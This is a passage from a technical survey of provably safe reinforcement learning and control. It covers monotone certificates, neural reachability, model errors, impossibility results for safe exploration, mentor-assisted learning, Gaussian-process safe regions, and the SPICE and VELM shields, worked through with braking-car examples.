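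This works if the forbidden states are those above some threshold, such as too many cars on any stretch of road. Alavi and colleagues prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate, so searching only for monotone certificates doesn't exclude any safe system. They train a neural network that is monotone by design and check it at the corners of a finite number of boxes. If the network passes every check, it is a valid certificate for all states.

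| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Coupled oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 9,007 | 7 minutes |
| Coupled oscillators, power-grid layout | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

The method needs only a simulator and the knowledge that the system is monotone, not equations or derivatives. Two earlier black-box methods failed on all three of these systems. On a model of interacting populations, the earlier methods succeeded with two variables but not with three, while the monotone method took ten seconds with 100 variables.

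These numbers aren't comparable with the quadrotor's because a quadrotor isn't monotone. It has the most lift when upright and loses some whether it tilts left or right, so raising the tilt angle can increase or decrease its later height, and no single corner is the worst case. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds can be loose, and their large examples are monotone without embedding.

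The proof that the number of queries grows only linearly also assumes that the number of boxes doesn't increase with the number of variables. That is plausible for a simple rule such as "no stretch of road above this density", but less so for a robot among obstacles. The training searches for a safe controller without maximizing any reward, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Such a controller could still serve as a backup policy for an agent that learns from rewards.

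### Neural approximations of reachability

For systems without such a structure, a neural network can replace the grid in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The best-known method is DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2020. It trains a network to predict the value V, the smallest safety margin under the best possible control. The training loss measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states and times. The memory required depends on the size of the network, which depends on how complicated the safe region is rather than directly on the number of variables. Bansal and Tomlin used DeepReach on problems with nine and ten variables, such as three vehicles avoiding one another, which are too large for an ordinary grid.

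A trained network's error is known only at the sampled points, so the network doesn't prove that a state is safe. If an engineer knew that the network never overestimated the car's value by more than 2 metres, every state with a predicted value of at least 2 metres would be safe. The engineer would lose 2 metres of road to this correction. The hard part is proving such a bound for every state.

*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* estimates the correction from simulated runs, so it guarantees only that, with a stated confidence, at most a stated fraction of the remaining states are unsafe. A hard guarantee would require a neural network verifier to bound the error everywhere, and the control certificates in the 2026 verification competition had only two to six inputs. DeepReach handles about as many variables as PS2-RL, but with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

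### Simplified models of walking robots

A humanoid robot with 29 joints has 70 state variables, a position and a speed for each joint plus twelve for the body as a whole. Its feet also make and break contact with the ground. Engineers who want a barrier function for such a robot often replace it with a reduced-order model, which keeps only the variables that matter for the safety rule. To avoid a wall, for instance, they may treat the robot as a point that moves at the commanded speed.

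For this point, the barrier condition limits the commanded speed towards the wall to at most αd, where d is the distance to the wall. With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 1 m/s. A separate walking controller then has to make the legs follow the command.

The real robot won't follow it exactly. Suppose its speed exceeds the command by at most e₀ at first, and this error shrinks at rate λ, so that it is at most e₀·e^(−λt) after t seconds. If λ is greater than α, solving the equation for d shows that the robot never reaches the wall as long as it starts at a distance of at least

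e₀ / (λ − α)

With e₀ = 0.4 m/s, λ = 2.5 and α = 0.5, this is 20 centimetres. If λ is smaller than α, the errors fade too slowly, and in the worst case the robot hits the wall from any starting distance. Molnar, Cosner and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021) and tried the method on a real drone and a real four-legged robot.

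The proof avoids the 70 variables by assuming that the tracking error shrinks at a required rate. For a simple vehicle, an engineer may be able to prove this. A legged robot's walking controller is often a neural network itself trained by reinforcement learning, and engineers usually measure how well it tracks commands instead of proving it. If the robot slips or stumbles, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

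CBF-RL, one of the methods in the quadrotor comparison, has been tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The policy was trained with a barrier condition and then ran without a shield. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in these tests, but no proof covers the motion of its joints and feet.

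## What is a proof worth when the model is wrong or missing?

Every safety proof described so far shows that the agent never enters a forbidden state if the model is correct. If the real dynamics differ from the model, the system may still be safe, but nobody has proved it.

Suppose an engineer measures the car's brakes on dry asphalt and sets b = 5 m/s² in the model, but on a wet day the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². When the car is 45 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s, the shield classifies the state as safe, with 5 metres to spare. But the car now needs 50 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall at 6.3 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment.

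A small error in the model of the brakes can lead to a serious crash. At the edge of the supposedly safe region, the predicted stopping distance equals the distance to the wall. If a car starts braking there and its brakes are 20% weaker than the model assumes, it hits the wall at 45% of its original speed. With brakes 5% weaker, it still hits at 22%, because the fraction of speed remaining is the square root of the relative error in braking force.

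Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, which compares each observed step with the model's equations, would detect the problem. After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 17.5 m/s, but the car is still moving at 18 m/s. A car that began braking 40 metres from the wall is by then 30.5 metres away and needs 40.5 metres to stop, so the alarm, though correct, comes too late to prevent a crash.

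### Too narrow to be true or too wide to be useful

The engineer can assume weaker brakes in the proof. If the proof assumes 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the guarantee still holds on the wet day. But the car then has to drive more slowly everywhere. With 50 metres of free road it may do at most 17.3 m/s, although its real brakes would allow 20. To cover ice as well, the engineer might have to assume 1 m/s². The car would then need 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and with 50 metres of free road it could do at most 10 m/s, even when the road is dry.

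A narrow bound may be false, but widening it rules out much useful driving. We can't choose the bound by mathematics alone, because the choice depends on evidence about real brakes and roads.

Better knowledge doesn't automatically make an agent safer. In an experiment in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with an accurate and confident prior belief about its environment behaved much less safely than one with a vaguer belief. The agent with the vaguer belief overestimated the chance of slipping into danger and stayed one square further from it. The better-informed agent correctly judged the risk to be lower and went closer, which exposed it to slips.

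### Controllers tested outside their model

Shih and colleagues tested safe sets computed from an incorrect mass. They simulated robot arms and a quadrotor whose true mass was up to 30% lower than the model assumed, and started them close to an obstacle. A safety policy took over whenever the robot's state was outside the safe set. Otherwise the robot acted freely, usually at random. One version kept the original model, and another updated its estimate of the mass from what it observed. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the robot avoided the obstacle.

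| System | State variables | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| Arm with three links | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Arm with three links and damped joints | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

The wrong mass was not the only possible cause of these failures. The safe sets were learned approximations rather than proved certificates, and the simulation added noise to the controls. The undamped three-link arm hit the obstacle in about 60% of runs even with an updated model, so a wrong mass can't explain most of its failures. The difference between the two columns is better evidence of the wrong mass's effect. From random starting positions, the robots seldom came near the obstacle and the two versions did about equally well, so tests on ordinary runs could miss the problem.

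The same paper shows both sides of the trade-off on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. When the model used a speed of 1.8 m/s and the true speed was 2.0 m/s, the vehicle turned too late and hit the obstacle. When the safe set allowed for any speed from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s, the vehicle stayed safe but swerved so early that it missed its goal. It reached the goal safely only when it narrowed the speed range as it drove.

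Formally verified shields have also failed outside their models. Fulton and Platzer's cruise control crashed when they disturbed the simulation, but only from very few starting states. A proof about a slightly wrong model can therefore have a lot of practical value, even though it no longer guarantees safety.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer pointed out that no existing formal method gave a guarantee once its modelling assumptions failed. They start with several candidate models, allow only actions that are safe under all of them, and discard a candidate when an observation contradicts it. For the car, the candidates might be brakes of 3, 4 and 5 m/s². Half a second of braking would cut the speed by 1.5, 2 or 2.5 m/s, which would identify the right candidate. The proof needs only one of the candidates to be accurate, but it gives no guarantee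 if none of them is, for example if the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s².

### Two environments that look the same

An agent that has no model and must find out everything for itself can't be both safe and fully effective.

Suppose the car comes to a bridge it has never crossed. In one environment the bridge is sound and opens up a much shorter route, and in another it collapses. The two environments are otherwise identical, including how the bridge looks from the road. A learner that never crashes in the second environment must never drive onto the bridge. Until it does, it makes the same observations in both environments, so it never crosses the sound bridge either and never gets the shorter route.

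Allowing a small risk of a crash helps only slightly. If the learner may crash with a probability of at most 1% when the bridge is weak, it can cross with a probability of at most 1% when the bridge is sound, so on average it gets at most 1% of the benefit of crossing. A better algorithm or a larger neural network doesn't help, because the learner's observations before it crosses don't show whether the bridge is weak or sound.

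*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In its version, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which.

### Impossibility results

Researchers have turned this argument into theorems about regret, the reward a learner loses by not following the best available policy. The usual goal in learning theory is sublinear regret, which means that the average regret per step shrinks to zero over time.

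In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 per step but can lose any amount. Suppose a run has 100 steps, all in situations very unlike the ones the agent knows, and committing always earns 1 in one environment and always loses 99 in the other. If the two environments are equally likely, an agent that never commits misses out on 100 in the good one, for an average loss of 50 across the two. An agent that commits even once loses at least 99 in the bad one, for an average loss of at least 49.5. In the general proof, the possible loss from committing grows with the length of the run, so both average losses grow in proportion to that length and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

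Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every action once. The paper also proves that this first try can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough.

The same limit appears in work on safety constraints. Bernasconi and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve both sublinear regret and safety in every round, even when it only chooses repeatedly among a few fixed options (cited in Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, 2024). *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives a general condition under which achieving both is impossible.

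*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies how much a learner must violate its constraints if it starts with no known safe actions. It gives each state a danger level and measures total violation by adding up the amounts by which visited states exceed a threshold. It proves that any algorithm with low regret in every environment has a total violation of at least order √(ST) in some environment, where S is the number of states and T the number of steps. At this rate, a run 100 times as long has about ten times the total violation and a tenth of the average violation per step. The paper's algorithm achieves this rate. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the algorithm's total violation stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, though for a car that limit may still allow several crashes.

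Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent must keep trying everything if it is to eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. With probability 1, any given event will then either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring.

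That theorem depends on a very ambitious and strange goal, under which an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there. Engineers don't need a car that learns to drive optimally in every computable universe. They can rule out most of those universes in advance, but that requires prior knowledge.

### Ways round the argument

The bridge argument has several premises, and each known way round it denies one of them.

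It assumes that a collapse is permanent. If the car could always be put back on the road, it could try the bridge and learn from the result. Plaut and colleagues note that most learning theory assumes this kind of recovery is possible, either by resetting the agent at intervals or by supposing that it can get from any state to any other. A simulator satisfies this assumption perfectly. But a programmer decides whether the simulated bridge holds, so someone still has to know how the real bridge behaves to build an accurate simulator.

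Another premise is that the car gets no hint before it commits itself. Smoothness, meaning that similar situations give similar rewards, can provide one. Liaw and Plaut assume smoothness and also that the existing policy works well in familiar situations. The agent can then explore gradually, because a slightly less familiar situation can only be slightly worse. They prove sublinear regret when situations are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but their bound gets exponentially worse with the number of variables that describe a situation. Smoothness also suits some dangers better than others. Braking a metre later moves the stopping point by a metre, but a bridge that carries 1.9 tonnes may collapse under 2.

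Early warning signals are a related way to avoid the problem. Tyres often squeal before they lose their grip, and a bridge may creak. Plaut and colleagues compare such signals to a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning that makes someone more careful about food, and they leave the idea to future work. A warning helps only if it comes while a safe action is still available, and the weak brakes in the earlier example gave no such warning.

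An agent can always fall back on a safe starting policy, such as "stay on this side of the river", but it still needs some reason to believe that a new action is safe. Stradi and colleagues limit the expected cost of each run rather than forbidding failure outright. Suppose the limit is 0.01, the known policy costs 0.005 and an untried policy could cost at most 1. The learner can then pick the untried policy on about one run in 200 and stay within the limit. If the known policy already cost 0.01, the learner couldn't experiment at all. Stradi and colleagues prove that the regret must depend on the gap between the limit and the known policy's cost, and *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) has a similar lower bound. But about one run in 200 could still end in failure, so the method doesn't suit dangers where a single failure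 is unacceptable.

Methods that learn a model of the dynamics also usually need a safe starting point. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) compares its assumption to the safe starting sets in earlier work. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to a safe policy when the learned model is too uncertain.

The argument also assumes that both environments are real possibilities. An engineer who has inspected the bridge can rule one out, and even rough knowledge is often enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of tigers, where knowing even a little about them is enough to tell which way of exploring is safer. Relying on such knowledge is probably the most common way around the argument, but it brings back the original difficulty because the knowledge may be wrong.

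### Asking for help

Finally, the car could ask someone who knows the bridge. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. The agent never observes how risky its actions were and learns only from the answers. The goal is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often.

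Sublinear regret would be too weak a goal here. A learner whose crashes grew with the square root of its trips would meet it, yet could crash 1,000 times in a million trips, a rate of 0.1%. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total extra probability of catastrophe over the whole run to approach zero as runs get longer.

Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and only a few hundred questions. The agent has to guess in nearly every section and is wrong about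 half the time. If a wrong choice carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about four in a million.

The positive theorem needs two assumptions that exclude this case. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, meaning that there is enough of a pattern for answers in some situations to predict answers in others. "Brake when the wall is closer than some distance" is such a pattern, provided that situations arise with some randomness. The other assumption, local generalization, is that advice carries over to similar situations:

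|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and L is a constant. If the mentor brakes fully at 45 metres, braking fully at 44 metres must be nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do there. The paper shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were catastrophic, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes, which a learner can't do even when the mentor's policy follows a learnable pattern.

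The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which picks an action by predicting the mentor's choice. Before acting, it looks for an earlier, similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The learning method keeps wrong predictions rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, both the extra risk and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks approach zero.

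The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if a car drives into the river, all the reward it misses afterwards counts as loss. Cohen and colleagues had earlier designed an agent, Mentee, that in the long run performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help with a probability that falls to zero. The 2025 theorem also bounds how much reward the agent loses along the way.

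The theorem's practical guarantee depends heavily on n, the number of variables that describe a situation. Over T steps, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and other factors, the bound for two variables is about 100,000 questions in a million steps, or an average of one for every ten steps. For the twelve variables of a quadrotor, it is about 590,000, and the average would not fall to one for every ten steps until after 10²⁶ steps. These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask far fewer questions, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would improve the limits considerably.

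The mentor also has to be good, since the agent learns to be about as safe as the mentor and no safer. The agent must also recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. If a car mistakes black ice for wet asphalt, for example, it will drive on without asking the mentor for help.

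## Can an agent learn the model and stay safe while learning it?

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't learn safely, but an engineer usually knows something about that environment. Someone who hasn't measured the car's brakes may still know that their strength is constant, that it changes smoothly with speed, or that a short equation describes it. The agent can then learn the rest from its own observations. Four designs differ mainly in how much they assume about the environment.

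| Design | Given at the start | Learned | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate models | Several complete models, one of them correct | Which models are wrong | Every step, with certainty |
| Gaussian process | A rough model, a limit on how abruptly the dynamics change, and a policy that is safe in a small region | The rough model's errors | Every step, with a stated probability |
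| SPICE | The forbidden states | A model of a single step | The next few steps, if the learned model is accurate |
| VELM | The forbidden states and the operations that the equations may contain | The equations | The whole task, if the learned model is accurate |

### Candidate models with proofs attached

In Fulton and Platzer's method, the agent takes only actions that are safe under every candidate model it hasn't yet ruled out. Each candidate needs its own safety proof, and writing dozens of proofs by hand would take too long. Fulton and Platzer therefore generate candidates with verification-preserving model updates, which take a model and its proof and return a changed model with a new, valid proof.

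Suppose the original model sets braking at exactly 5 m/s², and the engineer wants to allow an error of 1 m/s² either way. The update adds an error term to the equation of motion, changes the controller's test to use the weakest possible braking, 4 m/s², and rewrites the proof steps that used the old formulas. Other updates insert a measured value for an unknown parameter, or let a stationary obstacle move in a circle. One starts without any model, searches for linear differential equations that fit recorded data, and builds a matching controller and proof. Engineers would normally run these updates before the agent starts, because they take a lot of computation.

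An agent that never brakes learns nothing about its brakes, so it may have to assume the candidate model with the weakest brakes for a long time. Fulton and Platzer's agent can therefore favour safe actions that help it distinguish between the candidates. They prove that if such an action is available in every state, and the agent keeps choosing one with some fixed probability, it will eventually rule out the wrong candidate.

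They tested the method on cruise control with an unknown factor that multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. The agent never crashed in 1,000 training episodes, while their 2018 method crashed 204 times. In another test, a car crossed an intersection and then met a pedestrian who might step into the road. The agent restored all its candidates after the intersection, because what it had learned about the other car didn't help it predict the pedestrian.

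A finite list works for a pedestrian who either crosses or doesn't, but not for brakes, which can have any strength between 3 and 5 m/s². Feng and colleagues' method instead tightens bounds on unknown quantities as the agent runs. Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineer will tolerate.

Suppose the agent accepts a one-in-a-million chance that its lower bound on braking is wrong, and its sensor measures braking with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². From a single reading of 5 m/s², it can conclude only that the brakes deliver at least 2.6 m/s², so the car must allow 76 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If 25 readings average 5 m/s², the bound rises to 4.5 m/s² and the distance falls to 44 metres. The agent has to decide how many readings to combine before it sees their values. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable ones, and the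 chance of error would be higher than one in a million.

Feng and colleagues report that shielded agents never crashed in their four case studies, while unshielded agents still reached unsafe states after training in all but one environment. In one study, a robot that had to cross a river at night learned to use its lamp to look for the bridge. But the proof assumes that unknowns such as brake strength don't change. If it starts to rain after 25 readings on a dry road, the 4.5 m/s² bound on brake strength may no longer hold, and the method has no way to loosen it.

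### Gaussian processes

Sometimes nobody can write an equation with only a few unknowns. A Gaussian process can then learn the dynamics from measurements. The standard deviation of its predictions is small near past measurements and large far from them. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from an engineer's rough model and use a Gaussian process to learn its errors. Their safety proof assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all states x and actions u at once:

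‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ ≤ β·σ(x, u)

Here f is the true dynamics, μ the prediction, σ the standard deviation and β a constant that sets the width of the confidence interval.

They also assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in state or action changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Suppose a test at 20 m/s measures the car's braking at 5 m/s², and braking can change by at most 0.05 m/s² for each additional metre per second. The brakes must then deliver at least 4.8 m/s² at 24 m/s, even if they haven't been tested at that speed. If the limit were 1 m/s² for each metre per second, the guaranteed braking at 24 m/s would be only 1 m/s², and the test at 20 m/s would be of little use. The assumption can also be false, for example if tyres on a wet road start to slide above a certain speed.

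#### How the safe region grows

Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the safe region with a Lyapunov function. It gives every state a number that is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere, like the height of a point in a bowl. If the policy lowers this number at every step, the system moves down towards the target and can't climb out. The agent needs an initial policy that does this near the target, and then repeats four steps:

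1. It adjusts the policy, using what it has learned about the dynamics.
2. It finds the highest level of the bowl below which the policy is sure to move down, even under the worst dynamics within the confidence intervals. It checks this on a grid, with an extra margin for the states between grid points.
3. Among the actions that are sure to keep the system below that level, it tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain.
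4. It adds the measurement to the Gaussian process, which narrows the confidence intervals and usually allows a higher level.

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the safe region. It also states that after finitely many measurements the agent has explored everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen precision.

The method worked on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The rough model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the theoretical value of β was so cautious that Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2 instead. Two standard deviations cover a single normally distributed error about 95% of the time, but the theorem requires the intervals to hold at all states at once, so its guarantee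 doesn't apply to their experiment.

#### Data, dimensions and later work

Fitting an exact Gaussian process to N measurements takes about N³ operations, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as much work. The amount of data needed also grows with the number of variables. A grid with ten values for each of the pendulum's three inputs (angle, rotation speed and motor force) has 1,000 measurements, while the same grid for a quadrotor with twelve state variables and four action variables would have 10¹⁶. A good rough model can greatly reduce this number, because the agent then only has to learn the model's errors, which are small and smooth. The grid used in the safety check also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

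Later papers address these problems separately. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates the Gaussian process with a set of trigonometric functions and keeps a safety guarantee. Fitting M functions to N measurements takes about N·M² operations. With 10,000 measurements and 500 functions, that is 400 times fewer operations than an exact fit, though systems with more variables may need many more functions. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* proves a limit on how long safe exploration takes. Its method collects data where the model is still too uncertain, using only policies that are safe for every dynamics consistent with the data so far.

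*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an approach similar to candidate models. It draws many possible versions of the dynamics from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe under all of them. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics. A formal guarantee can require a large number of draws, but the paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice. An engineer who uses the smaller number has good experimental evidence but no formal guarantee.

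*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* relies on a backup policy computed in advance and on a well-calibrated Gaussian process, which the paper describes as often quick to obtain. Neural networks handle large amounts of data more easily than Gaussian processes, and Ma and colleagues add conformal error bounds to a neural network. Even so, in 2026 *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* described methods that guarantee safety throughout learning as computationally hard to scale to many dimensions.

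### SPICE

REVEL needed an engineer to write a worst-case model by hand. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduced SPICE, which removes this requirement by learning its model from the agent's own experience.

The weakest precondition of a program is the least restrictive condition on its input that guarantees a desired output. If a program adds 1 to a number and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is that the number is greater than −1. SPICE treats the learned model as the program and the safety specification as the desired output. It then works backwards to a condition on the agent's next actions.

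Suppose the car is travelling at 19 m/s and must not exceed 20. It picks an acceleration every half second, and the model's prediction of the new speed can be off by 0.1 m/s:

v′ = v + 0.5a + e, with e between −0.1 and 0.1

In the worst case, both errors add to the speed over the next two actions, a₀ and a₁. The car stays within the limit after one step if 19.1 + 0.5a₀ ≤ 20, and after two steps if 19.2 + 0.5a₀ + 0.5a₁ ≤ 20. These conditions simplify to a₀ ≤ 1.8 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 1.6. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², SPICE reduces this only to 1.8, because the car can still meet the second condition by braking at 0.2 m/s² at the next step.

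The conditions are this simple because SPICE replaces its learned model at every step with a linear approximation around the current state. It adds a bound on the error, and a quadratic program then finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

Obstacles complicate the calculation because a robot can avoid a square obstacle by staying to the left of it, to the right, in front or behind. Over five steps, these four regions can occur in 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences. SPICE considers only plans that stay in one region for all five steps, which leaves four cases. This excludes some safe plans, but often not many, because the regions overlap at the corners and a later plan can switch regions there.

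#### Why SPICE looks only five steps ahead

A check with a short horizon can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. Suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, it can brake at 5 m/s², and each step lasts half a second. If it coasts for one step and then brakes fully for four, it is still 5 metres from the wall, so coasting passes a five-step check. But the car is then moving at 10 m/s and needs 10 metres to stop. The check would have to cover seven steps to detect the crash.

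A longer horizon has its own problem, because the linear approximation is accurate only near the current state. Near the upright position, for example, a linear model of a pendulum replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. The error is about 0.0002 at 0.1 radians but 0.16 at 1 radian. Errors in the learned model also add up from step to step. Anderson and colleagues found that very long horizons increased violations on several tasks. The allowance for error became so large that no sequence of actions satisfied the condition, and SPICE had to use a simple backup controller that couldn't always keep the system safe. A horizon of five steps worked well on most tasks.

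#### Violations during training

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on REVEL's ten tasks. The systems are small. The pendulum has two state variables, and a robot moving in a plane has four. They compared SPICE with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and with a version of their system in which a neural network predicted the long-term risk of each action.

| Task | CPO | Neural risk prediction | SPICE |
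|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road in two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road in two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle beside the path | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |

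On average, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than neural risk prediction, and it usually earned nearly as much reward as CPO. But it still had more than a thousand violations on each of three tasks, which is a lot for a method that checks every action. Neural risk prediction did slightly better on two of those three tasks and clearly better on cruise control. Anderson and colleagues suggest that neural risk prediction can recognize dangers more than five steps ahead.

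### VELM

Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, extend the check to the whole task with a system called VELM. It learns a formula instead of a neural network or a local approximation. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, built from variables, constants, the four basic operations of arithmetic, sine and cosine. For the car, it might find

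d′ = d − 0.5v − 0.125a and v′ = v + 0.5a

where a is the acceleration over a half-second step. Formulas like these are much easier to verify over many steps than neural networks. VELM also measures the largest error that the formula makes on the data so far, and the verifier allows an error of that size at every step.

The agent's policy is still a neural network, which would be hard to verify. VELM therefore trains a simpler controller to imitate it, using a separate linear formula for the action at each time step. The verification tool Flow* computes the reachable sets of this controller for the whole task. If these sets include forbidden states, VELM adjusts the controller's coefficients. Flow* provides no derivatives, so VELM tries small random changes and measures how much each one reduces the violation.

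During exploration, the network may act freely as long as every possible next state lies in the verified sets. Otherwise, the linear controller takes over. So VELM, like REVEL, never has to verify a neural network.

#### What if the equations have a different form?

VELM's permitted formulas suit a swinging pole or a moving cart, but they cannot include "if" conditions. For example, when a car brakes too hard, its wheels may lock and its tyres suddenly lose some grip. VELM could only approximate this jump with a smooth formula and allow for a larger error. If the error became too large, the verifier might fail to find a safe controller.

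A formula can also fit all the data and still be wrong elsewhere. If a pendulum has never swung further than 0.1 radians, noisy measurements may not show whether its motion depends on the angle or on the sine of the angle. The two formulas differ by less than 0.2% within that range but by about 19% at 1 radian, and an agent could not predict that larger gap from the largest error it has seen so far.

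#### Results

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten tasks, including six from the SPICE benchmarks. The largest was LALO20, a model of a molecular network with seven state variables. Two of the cart-pole tasks reward the agent for moving close to the edge of the safe region. The table shows how often each system's shield intervened and how long VELM spent building its shields.

| Task | Interventions, VELM | Interventions, SPICE | Time to build VELM's shields |
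|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% | 17 s |
| Cruise control | 23% | 78% | 57 s |
| Obstacle beside the path | 11% | 70% | 33 s |
| Obstacle in the path | 26% | 34% | 437 s |
| Road in two dimensions | 3% | 18% | 62 s |
| Car racing | 17% | 44% | 209 s |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 12% | 81% | 177 s |
| Cart-pole, moving sideways | 16% | 55% | 385 s |
| Cart-pole, swinging | 1% | 78% | 11 s |
| LALO20 | 49% | 79% | 808 s |

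VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and almost none once it had a model. It also intervened less than SPICE on every task except the pendulum, where SPICE's shield hardly acted. On nine of the ten tasks, VELM earned about as much reward as soft actor-critic, which had no safety rules. The exception was LALO20, where VELM intervened on almost half the steps.

These results strongly support learning equations when the system follows short ones. Most of the tasks are simulations built from such equations, so they don't test VELM on the irregular behaviour of real tyres or brakes. Shields also took 70% of VELM's computing time on the seven-variable task, compared with 28% on average.

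### Why do violations remain if every step is verified?

At first there is no model to verify anything against. SPICE and VELM both collect their first data by running an untrained policy without a shield. For SPICE this takes ten full episodes, each of which could end in a crash if the agent were driving a real car. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting from a cautious model and refining it, but an engineer has to supply that model.

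Later violations can happen because the shield checks actions against the learned model rather than the real environment. As the policy improves, it visits new states where the model may be less accurate. When an observation falls outside VELM's error bound, VELM fits a new model, but by then the agent has acted on the old one.

The theorems account for this by assuming a probability δ that the model is wrong at any one step. SPICE and VELM are then safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. This bound shrinks with every step, so to guarantee a 99% probability of safety over 200 steps, the model can be wrong on only about one step in 20,000. Neither method proves that its learned model is this accurate. SPICE can also fail with an accurate model, because of its short horizon.

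### Models written as programs

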